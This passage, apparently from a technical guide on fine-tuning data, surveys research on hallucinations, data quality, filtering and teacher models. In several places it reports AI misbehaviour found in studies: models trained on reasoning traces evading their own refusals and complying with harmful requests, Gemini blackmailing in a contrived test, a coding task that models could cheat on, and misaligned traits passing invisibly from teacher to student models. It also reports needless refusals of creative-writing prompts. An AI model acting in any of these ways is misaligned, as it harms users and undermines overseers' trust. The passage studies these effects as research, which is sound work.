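Researchers had suspected that this habit causes hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first large controlled test. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions, using ten prompts per question. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, or 170 answers per question. They sorted the facts by how often these answers were right. The last column of the table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts, first at its best point and then after 50 epochs.

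| Category | Starting model's answers | Share of facts | Accuracy after training on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% | 95.6 → 55.8 |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Weakly known | Only samples ever right | 17% | 6.5 → 12.2 |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 0.6 → 3.2 |

The test questions did not overlap with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew. After 50 epochs it had learned every unknown fact in the training set and got nearly half of the highly known test questions wrong.

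In further runs, Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the others. Up to then the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them barely changed the score. Afterwards, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the model learned them:

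$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\,f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Each $f$ is the number of examples of that kind the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set. When half the training examples are unknown, the last term predicts a loss of about four points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8. A similar linear equation fitted accuracy on seven types of question left out of the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds.

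Training only on "maybe known" facts, which the model already got right some of the time, gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for "highly known" facts.

### Small pockets of unknown facts

Few developers train for 50 epochs, but stopping early may not be enough protection. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large effects after three epochs. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining on biographies, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They reserved half of the 2,000 known people for testing.

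When all the training questions about one attribute involved unknown people, accuracy on test questions about that attribute fell by more than half, even though the model had already learned those answers. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

The concentration of unknown facts mattered more than their overall number. When Dang and colleagues replaced some of the known people with unknown ones, accuracy declined slowly at first. When they deleted the known people, so that every example of one question type, such as universities, was unknown, accuracy dropped sharply, even when unknown facts made up less than 2 percent of the whole training set. Part of that drop may come from having fewer examples of the question type. Even so, a training set with a low overall share of unknown facts may still reduce accuracy if those facts are all in one type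 of question.

To find the mechanism, Dang and colleagues measured how much attention went to the person's name as the model began to state the fact. Attention is the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Training on unknown people reduced attention to the name, and accuracy fell too. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values prevented much of the loss in accuracy. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell further under the penalty while accuracy improved, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

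The damage spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. Unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy on that task by 25.6 percent. The loss was 16.6 percent on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7 percent on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

Dang and colleagues also found a simple repair, which is to put some known facts at the very end of training. When these made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped much less.

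### Forgetting and unfounded answers

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a habit of answering explains these losses. If it did, any unknown fact should do about the same damage. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that invented places lie in real countries, giving some places names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places it had known by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4.

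Names that were partly code fell in between. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for fully name-like places, in the same order as the similarity between the new names and real cities inside the untrained model. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's factual memory as a table that new facts overwrite in part. After one step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$, the logit of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by

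$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $k$ is the model's internal representation of a subject, $u$ is the output direction of an answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Like Ren and Sutherland's equation, this one multiplies a prediction error by a similarity. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's prediction for Milan towards Greece because its representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap.

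This is good evidence that interference between similar facts causes most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about the habit of asserting, because Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model used to answer correctly. That habit should show most on questions the model could never answer, where it ought to decline.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on three versions of a general instruction data set. All three had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the factual claims in the answers were all known to the model in one version, half known in another and all unknown in the third. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. The model trained on known claims declined 214 times, the one trained on half-known claims 13 times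 and the one trained on unknown claims 4 times. In the biographies they did write, 52, 40 and 39 percent of the claims were correct, respectively. Since the number of refusals in training was the same, training on unknown claims must have made the models answer where they should have declined. However, the versions also differed in the length of their answers, and the test covers only one model and one data set.

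Both accounts hold, but for different errors, and those errors call for different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from a copy of the model saved after one epoch on known facts. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. When the developer wants to change only behaviour, training just the attention layers also works. A model trained this way learned 1 percent of the unknown facts and kept 93 percent accuracy on the old ones. Neither remedy has been shown to make a model decline questions it can't answer, and that behaviour depends on what the demonstrations contain.

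### New words in unrelated answers

Training on a new fact can also change a model's answers on other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each ending in one of 12 keywords. One text about hurricanes claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

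Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its own text before training, with very little priming when that probability was above about 1 in 1,000. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to cause priming. A developer can check the keyword's initial probability in the starting model before training.

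The cause remains unclear. One possible explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger update, which also changes the model's predictions more in other contexts. Priming did increase along with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

Sun and colleagues reduced priming by rewriting the text, adding statements that led up to the surprising keyword and made it more predictable. For the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the effect by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in the other two models, which still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8 percent of weight updates cut priming by 96 percent in PaLM 2, though nobody has a good explanation of why that works.

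### Facts learned in one form only

New facts often don't spread far enough, even though new words spread too far. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that when the models were given the description and asked for the name, they were no more likely to produce the right name than random words. This is partly because training on that sentence raises the probability of the film after the name, but the loss has no term for the probability of the name after the film.

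More data doesn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and appear in few forms. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens. They reduced it by also training on each text in reverse word order, with names kept intact.

The same models handle reversals well when the facts are in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the celebrity data either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then had it choose between four names. It was almost always right with the whole data set in the prompt, but almost never right after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored well below the 25 percent expected from guessing because it always chose names it had learned to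 predict during training.

The gap was smaller in a richer data set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals, probably because other sentences supported the reversed fact. Prompting still did better than fine-tuning on reversals and simple deductions. Neither method did well on categories with only one stated fact in the data.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's skill with prompts to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and draw inferences linking each document to the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data matched prompting on the celebrity reversals and often beat it elsewhere. Training data should therefore state a fact in each direction the model will need to use it.

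It is safer for a training document to state the correct figure than to deny a wrong one. If a document says that the shop does not offer a 90-day return period, training raises the probability of "90-day" in that sentence. Some of the increase is likely to carry over to the same sentence without "not", because the wording is nearly identical. Researchers call it negation neglect when a model trained on denials of a claim comes to treat the claim as true.

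### Documents or conversations

The form of the training text also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching Anthropic's models the contents of Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. In one, the models trained on synthetic documents that resembled pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. In the other, they trained on the same documents turned into conversations. Claude wrote a user question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document served as the answer.

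Every style of document they tried beat its chat version on recall of the facts and on avoiding hallucinations. On open-ended questions about the model's values, documents were only slightly better. (Anthropic also uses such documents to change how its models act, which a later section covers.)

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models absorb most of their knowledge from documents during pretraining, and learn from chat data mainly how to use it. Training on a chat answer full of unfamiliar claims might teach the model that the claims are true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic. This explanation fits what Becker and colleagues found about refusals, but Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the cause. The comparison comes from one company and concerns one unusual subject, so it's a reason to try documents first, but it doesn't prove that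 they always work better.

Training on documents doesn't solve every problem in this section. Sun and colleagues saw priming whether they inserted their texts into continued pretraining on Wikipedia or into instruction tuning. Interference between similar names should also occur in both formats, if Kaplan and colleagues are right about its cause.

### Checking the facts before training

A developer can deal with most of this before training starts. The first step is to list the factual claims in each response that the prompt doesn't supply. If the prompt includes the returns policy, the demonstration teaches the assistant to read a policy, and it doesn't matter whether the model already knew the 45 days. Facts that change often, such as prices and stock, usually belong in the prompt.

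The next step is to test the starting model on the remaining claims. In the main experiment by Becker and colleagues, another model wrote five differently worded questions about each claim, and the starting model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. By this rule, 79 percent of the factual claims in 3,468 ordinary demonstrations counted as known for Qwen3-4B-Base. The rewriting model then removed the unknown claims, or replaced the whole response with a refusal if too little remained.

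For the 500 biographies, the table compares this with standard SFT and with a filter that uses less compute and drops claims that the starting model gives a low probability.

| Training data | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Filtered by probability | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Tested with questions and rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

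The stricter method made the answers more reliable but halved the number of correct claims. The filter, which takes little compute, improved accuracy while losing almost no correct claims, so it's a sensible default when refusals cause serious problems. Scores on coding, mathematics and other general tests changed little under either method.

Claims that the model gets right at least sometimes can stay. For each unknown claim, the developer has three options:

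- **Drop it** if the response still does its job. The refund assistant can ask for the order number without mentioning the 45 days.
- **Hedge it** if customers will ask about such things and the model should admit that it doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers in a half-unknown set with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43 to 62 percent. It answered only 59 percent of them, though, so its correct answers fell from 43 to 36 percent of all questions.
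- **Move it to documents** if the model has to know it. The documents should state the fact in several wordings and directions, and lead up to any keyword whose probability is below about 1 in 1,000.

After the document stage, the developer should repeat the test and write chat demonstrations only for facts the model has now learned. Repeating the test is also useful between rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, because training can strengthen or weaken the model's knowledge of a fact. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on "maybe known" facts and then sorted all the facts again. About 3 percent of the unknown facts had become at least partly known without appearing in the training data, while 21 percent of the highly known facts had dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes were sampling noise, but Li and colleagues attribute a large part to the training.

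The evaluation then needs three extra sets of questions. Questions about facts the starting model knew will reveal forgetting, questions about products that don't exist will reveal unfounded answers, and requests the model can easily handle will reveal needless refusals. Becker and colleagues found that training on their rewritten data led the model to refuse 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

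## Judging the quality of the demonstrations

A model that fits its demonstrations well matches their frequencies, so a flaw in 5 percent of the demonstrations will show up in about 5 percent of the model's responses to similar prompts.

The harm done by flawed demonstrations depends on where the flaws are. If each step of a 20-step worked solution has an independent 5 percent chance of an error, 64 percent of solutions contain at least one. If a flaw appears in 5 percent of demonstrations and depends on a single token, greedy decoding keeps it out of the output, and sampling at a temperature of 0.6 cuts its rate to about 0.7 percent. Flaws also cluster. Suppose the refund assistant pays immediately in 50 of its 1,000 demonstrations, and all 50 are among the 60 where the customer threatens to sue. The model will then learn to immediately pay about 83 percent of customers who threaten to sue,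 and almost nobody else.

### What "high quality" can mean

People use "good data" to refer to at least four properties. A demonstration is correct if its claims and final answer are right. It is complete if it does everything the prompt asks and includes every step the answer depends on. A set of demonstrations is consistent if they all handle the same situation in the same way. A demonstration has visible working if it includes the reasoning that led to the answer.

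A demonstration can have some of these properties without the others. A solution that gives the right number but leaves out the steps is correct but incomplete. If one writer always asks for the order number and another always asks for the customer's email address, each response may be fine on its own, but the model will learn to ask for one or the other at random.

Whether a demonstration counts as correct also depends on who or what checked it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of about 150 studies, that rule-based checkers can reject answers equivalent to the right one, and that superficial cues can sway a model acting as judge. Calling a data set "verified" therefore means only that a particular checker accepted its answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues also warn that a long reasoning trace isn't necessarily a good one, because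 it may rationalise an answer that the writer reached some other way.

For agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, a complete demonstration includes recovery from mistakes. Developers often clean an agent's transcripts until only the successful actions remain. As Li and colleagues note in the survey, this deletes the failures and retries, so the model never sees how to recover. But if the failures were left in, SFT would make them more probable. Developers can avoid this by masking the failed actions from the loss, as they do with prompts, so that the actions stay in the text but the model trains only on the recovery.

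### LIMA and what came after

The best-known argument for quality over quantity is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. They made the prompts as varied as they could and kept the responses in one style. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, used the first person or referred to other answers.

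Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43 percent of cases and tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, once with their filters and once without. ChatGPT graded the model's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and the filters raised the average by half a point. The filters selected for both quality and style, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

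Later work, including the tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis described earlier, showed that the lesson applies more narrowly. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 examples from each of ten data sets and found no substantial advantage for LIMA over Alpaca or UltraChat, another general chat collection. Their models were much smaller than the original LIMA model, and most of their tests scored knowledge, mathematics and code rather than how good an answer seems to a reader. The two results are compatible, because careful curation in a single style can help a model win comparisons between chat answers but add little to its performance on questions with objective answers.

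Researchers have since used small sets of demonstrations to teach reasoning, with data sets such as LIMO and s1. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, a few demonstrations are enough for reasoning only when the starting model is already close to having the skill.

### The same questions with different answers

Ren and colleagues compare answer quality most directly. They trained Qwen3-14B on each of four sets of about 20,000 examples, using the same training schedule. One set contains the verified reasoning traces that produced the differences between model sizes described earlier. Three of the sets have the same mathematics questions but different answers. The table shows the model's scores, in percent, after training on each set.

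| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Verified long traces with answers | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the traces | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Uneven human solutions (NuminaMath) | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Traces from an arithmetic game (Countdown) | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

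Removing the traces isolates the effect of visible working, since the questions and the final step-by-step solutions stay the same. Training on correct, orderly solutions without traces barely changed the score on competition mathematics, while training with the traces more than quadrupled it. But the traces also gave the model far more text to train on and led it to write longer answers in the tests, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the working and how much from the extra length.

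Training on reasoning traces didn't improve everything. The model trained without them was safer, followed explicit instructions better, and scored higher with a reward model on open-ended answers. After training on the traces, models complied with harmful requests much more often, although the training data were all mathematics. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67 percent of responses, compared with 31 percent after training without traces and 6 percent in the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces strengthen a tendency to work around obstacles, including the model's own refusals.

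The NuminaMath solutions answer the same questions, and like the traceless answers they contain no long reasoning. People wrote them, often skipping steps. Training on them cut the programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 percent, whereas the traceless answers raised it slightly. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to quality, but the writer changed too: a Qwen model wrote the traceless answers, and text from its own family may suit a Qwen student better. (The next section takes up that fit.)

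The gap also appeared in InternLM2.5-20B, which comes from a different developer. Its programming score fell from 17.6 to 3.9 percent after training on the human solutions but was 17.9 percent after training on the traceless ones, so the Qwen models' similarity to each other can't explain the whole gap. Machine-written text may still be easier for any language model to learn from than human shorthand. The evidence shows that the human solutions made poor demonstrations, but showing that the missing steps were responsible would require an experiment in which one writer produced both full and abridged versions.

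In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Its traces contain a lot of trial, backtracking and checking, but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Training on them raised the base model's AIME score from 14.7 to 41.7 percent, which shows that the procedure alone can transfer well. Training on answers to real mathematics problems without traces gave only 17.0 percent, even though those problems cover much more ground than the game.

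The mathematics traces did better still, at 66.0 percent, which suggests that relevant content helps beyond the procedure itself. This comparison is weaker evidence because the questions also differ. The transfer also depended on the starting model. Countdown traces raised InternLM's MATH500 score only from 53.7 to 54.5 percent, perhaps because a search procedure is of little use to a model without enough knowledge to apply it.

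### Predicting which data will help

Ren and colleagues compared four training sets. Harada and colleagues trained 1,070 models by fine-tuning 12 base models, each with roughly 7 billion weights, on data from ten data sets covering general chat, code, mathematics and older language tasks. They looked for properties of the data that predicted improvement on 12 benchmarks.

The data's perplexity under the base model was the best predictor of gains from fine-tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Across many models and tasks, data with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Example length predicted gains only modestly. Topic similarity between the data and the benchmark was also a weaker predictor than perplexity, though mathematics data did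 help most with mathematics. The value of a given data set still varied considerably between base models.

This evidence is correlational. The ten data sets differ in many ways, and perplexity may be a proxy for some of those differences, such as format or the kind of author. Lower perplexity also can't always be better, since demonstrations with a perplexity near 1 would teach the model almost nothing.

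A theoretical argument from 2026 seems to recommend the opposite. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, conclude that SFT works best with a small set of examples that the pretrained model finds hard. They study a transformer with one simplified attention layer. Each prompt lists inputs $x$ with outputs $y = \langle w, x\rangle$, and the model has to infer the hidden weights $w$. The demonstrations show a series of estimates that approach $w$ step by step. If training runs until the loss reaches zero and moves the layer's weights as little as possible, their main block ends at

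$$V_* = -\eta\,\Omega\,\Phi^{\dagger} \;-\; \Gamma_0^{-1}\left(I - \Phi\Phi^{\dagger}\right)$$

The second term contains the pretrained solution, $-\Gamma_0^{-1}$. The columns of $\Omega$ are the hidden weights of the training prompts, and those of $\Phi$ are the same weights multiplied by the covariance of each prompt's inputs. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, and $\eta$ sets how fast the demonstrated estimates approach $w$. The product $\Phi\Phi^{\dagger}$ projects onto the directions of input space that the demonstrations cover. In those directions, the first term replaces what the model learned in pretraining, while the pretrained solution remains unchanged in all the others.

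Demonstrations therefore help most in directions where pretraining left the model weak, which are the examples that are hard for it. They do harm when they overlap with directions the model already handles well, because a rough estimate from limited data then replaces a good one. When Javanmard and colleagues simulated some of this overlap, the error fell as they added examples and then rose again. With strong overlap, the error never returned to its lowest point, even with very large training sets. A larger transformer, with 9.5 million weights, showed the same turning point on the same regression task.

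Linear regression is very different from language modeling, and evidence from real models doesn't support keeping the set of demonstrations small for its own sake. When Ren and colleagues held the number of training steps and epochs equal, training on about 20,000 mathematics traces gave an AIME score of 66.0 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for 2,500 traces. The theory supports choosing examples where the model is weak more strongly than it supports stopping at a thousand examples.

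A difficult problem can have a solution with low perplexity, because difficulty describes how often the model solves the problem, while perplexity describes the text of the solution. A model may fail a problem nine times in ten and still find each line of a good solution fairly likely, given the lines before it. Such a problem and its solution look like a good demonstration, although neither study tested the combination. Li and colleagues stress in the survey that the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful for another and trivial for a third. A developer therefore learns little from a label such as "medium difficulty" without knowing the model, the sampling settings and the checker.

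### Why deleting bad demonstrations often fails

Deleting flawed demonstrations has had surprisingly poor results, which matter most for safety. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only Gemini's SFT after pretraining with the production versions, which had further training such as RL. The two kinds of model behaved much alike in moral dilemmas, in refusing harmful and harmless requests, in a coding task that they could cheat on, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

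Google DeepMind limits the finding to Gemini and says it may change in later versions. The tests could also miss what RL changes, and some of the SFT responses may come from models already trained with RL. Still, if pretraining and SFT together account for most of these traits, editing the SFT data looks like a promising way to change them.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) tests that idea on traits that Gemini shows and Olmo 3, an open model, does not. One is date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. Another is blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts and varied only who wrote the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model showed both traits. With Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek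 R1, both largely disappeared. The responses were therefore the main cause, more than the prompts or the pretraining. (A third trait, expressing distress after users repeatedly call its answers wrong, depended little on the writer.)

The researchers then looked for the responses that caused the date confusion and the blackmail. On 734 of the prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts and their responses had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail, using the 540 prompts where either model's response involved role-play.

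This fits the way SFT suppresses an output, by demonstrating a different one. Deleting a flawed response stops training the model towards the flaw but doesn't train it away from the flaw, whereas replacing the response trains the model to give a different one. After a deletion, how the model handles dated documents depends on what carries over from the remaining 9,000 or so responses, all written in Gemini's manner. Google DeepMind leave open how these responses pass on the date confusion. The filter may have missed mild instances, or the responses may together suggest an assistant with a particular character that includes date confusion.

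The same experiments show the limits of the 5 percent rule. When the researchers mixed the two sources at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of responses from Gemini. But blackmail increased when they added Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from a safety data set, less than 1 percent of the total. Frequency matching describes how a model behaves in situations where the flaw occurs in the data, but it doesn't predict how a small share of flawed demonstrations will affect behavior in situations the data don't contain.

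Attempts to trace more ordinary habits to particular examples have been no more successful. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 25,000 examples with LoRA. For each of seven behaviours, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid, they scored how much each example was likely to contribute, using several methods that included a language model as judge and estimates based on gradients. Removing the highest-scoring 10 percent and retraining generally worked no better than removing 10 percent at random. About 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the retrained model still said it.

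Refusal was the exception, and a second experiment suggests why. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the behaviours, but it didn't increase refusals at all. Rosser and Lee think the model had already picked up an assistant's general manner in earlier training, and almost any SFT data would bring it out. If so, those behaviours don't come from a small group of examples that a filter could remove. The model does seem to have learned refusal from the SFT data in the first experiment.

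Their scoring methods did work on a flaw with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time. The judge model caught 97.3 percent of the bad examples, and removing them cut the rate to zero. A simple classifier on the model's internal activations caught 76.4 percent, and removing those cut the rate to 2.7 percent. Removing half of the mixture at random left the rate at 13.9 percent. Filtering is therefore worth trying when the bad examples are easy to identify and the behaviour comes only from them.

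One of Rosser and Lee's results also counts against relying on replacement. They stripped every bold marker from the training text, and the model used bold in as many answers as before, so removing a feature from the data doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing it. If the model had matched the frequencies in its training data, bold would have become rare. But a model does this only when it fits its data closely, and a short LoRA run on 1 percent of OLMo's SFT data may have been too weak to override what the model had learned earlier.

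### Traits that no reader can find

Demonstrations can sometimes pass on traits that a reader can't detect in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on another model's outputs takes on that model's traits, even when the outputs have no visible connection with them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount the main examples in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that loved owls came to prefer owls. Students trained on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies, became misaligned themselves, although the researchers had filtered the data to remove such traits. Later work traced the effect to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently, though none of those tokens would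 look wrong to a reader.

Askin and colleagues tested whether a teacher has to write the training text for its traits to pass to a student. They trained a teacher to give harmful responses, then had a fresh copy of the original model learn from it on harmless prompts. The student picked up the harmful tendency through ordinary SFT, and picked it up more strongly when it wrote its own responses and the teacher supplied only the token probabilities. Filtering the text therefore can't be a complete defence, because the teacher's probabilities can pass on the trait even when the student writes the text. The damage was easy to reverse by having the student learn from a well-behaved teacher.

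Subliminal learning in this strict sense depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Google DeepMind therefore doubt that it explains Gemini's date confusion, which passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a model with different starting weights. They also found that students' scores tended to follow their teachers' without matching them. In both cases, testing the teacher's behaviour reveals a risk that reading its outputs may miss.

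### An inspection procedure

The following checks come after the test of factual claims in the previous section. They are for a developer who has already written the evaluation and its scoring rule.

1. Score the demonstrations with the same rule that will score the trained model.
2. Group the demonstrations by situation and count the choices made in each group. For the refund assistant, the groups might be requests with an order number, requests without one, and threats to sue. A low overall failure rate can hide a group in which most responses fail.
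3. Read a random sample from every group, looking for skipped steps and conflicting policies. With 59 examples, the chance of seeing at least one instance of a 5 percent flaw is 95 percent. For a 1 percent flaw it takes about 300.
4. Check the checker. Read some responses that it accepted and some that it rejected, and follow a few reasoning traces line by line, since a right answer can hide a faulty step.
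5. Compute each response's perplexity under the starting model and read the extremes. Very high values often point to garbled text, a response cut off midway or a missing step, while responses with values near 1 have little left to teach. For problems with checkable answers, record how often the starting model already solves each one.
6. Repair a flawed response by writing a better one for the same prompt. (Adding the reasons for a behaviour is a separate technique, which a later section covers.) If deletion is the only option, train a second model after deleting the same number of demonstrations at random, because without that comparison an apparent improvement may have nothing to do with the filter.
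7. If a model wrote the responses, run the evaluation on that model too, including the tests for unwanted traits.
8. Keep a record with each demonstration of its source, its writer, the version of the checker and any filter applied, and make sure that no evaluation prompt has slipped into the set. When the trained model later does something unexpected, the record lets the developer swap the responses from one source at a time and retrain.

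## Choosing who writes the demonstrations

A developer could get the refund assistant's demonstrations from three kinds of writer. The shop's staff know how they want to treat customers, but they write slowly and in many styles. A stronger model can write thousands of replies in an afternoon. The model being trained can also write replies from a prompt that describes the policy, and the developer then trains it on those replies without the prompt. Replies from all three could pass every check in the previous section and still have very different effects on the model's other abilities.

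Text written by the model being trained (the student) is on-model, and text written by a person or another model (the teacher) is off-model. On-model text is also on-policy if the student, in its current state, sampled it from the training prompts. Suppose a developer tells a model to talk like a pirate, records its answers, and trains it on them under an ordinary system prompt. The answers are off-policy, because the model wouldn't normally talk that way, but they are still on-model. Researchers who tried this on several models found little or no loss of ability, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some of the pirate mannerisms. Training on answers from other models often did much more harm.

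### What another model's answers can cost

In the main part of the same May 2026 experiments, the researchers used LoRA to train students on various teachers' answers to Alpaca's ordinary chat requests. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores mostly held up on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, some students did much worse, while others changed little. The losses on MATH-500 were largest on the hardest problems. These losses remained when the researchers removed the few mathematics problems from Alpaca, so bad mathematics in the training data wasn't the cause.

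An MMLU answer takes one token, but an olympiad problem usually needs a long worked solution. A developer who tests only instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge could therefore miss the damage.

Imitating a weaker teacher doesn't seem to fully explain why students lose ability. Weaker teachers did tend to do more damage, but Qwen students also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A line fitted across the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good.

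The perplexity of the teacher's answers under the student was only weakly related to the loss, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that surprising text changes the weights erratically. Lists of three-digit numbers from a teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less damage.

The researchers also considered whether training simply adds noise to the weights. They trained students on a half-and-half mixture in which a label in the system prompt, "mode A" or "mode B", separated the student's style of answer from the teacher's. The students kept their ability in mode A and lost it only in mode B, whereas noise should have hurt both. (A 70-billion-weight Llama model was an exception under full fine-tuning, and did worse in both modes.)

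The explanation they favour is that the teacher's answers push the student into an unfamiliar reasoning style, which it uses badly. Qwen models, for instance, lay out their mathematics with LaTeX and headings. They stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which rarely writes that way. Five results support this account:

- A small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers, unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of the lost performance.
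- Starting a damaged Qwen model's response with text from the original Qwen also helped. The same openings helped Llama models much less, so they weren't just giving away part of the solution.
- Number lists, which contain no reasoning to imitate, did little damage.
- Two Qwen3 models that can reason before answering lost less when they trained with reasoning switched off and took the tests with it on.
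- Putting ten of the teacher's answers in the system prompt during training, and removing them for the tests, protected some students. Ten answers from a Qwen model in the same place never did.

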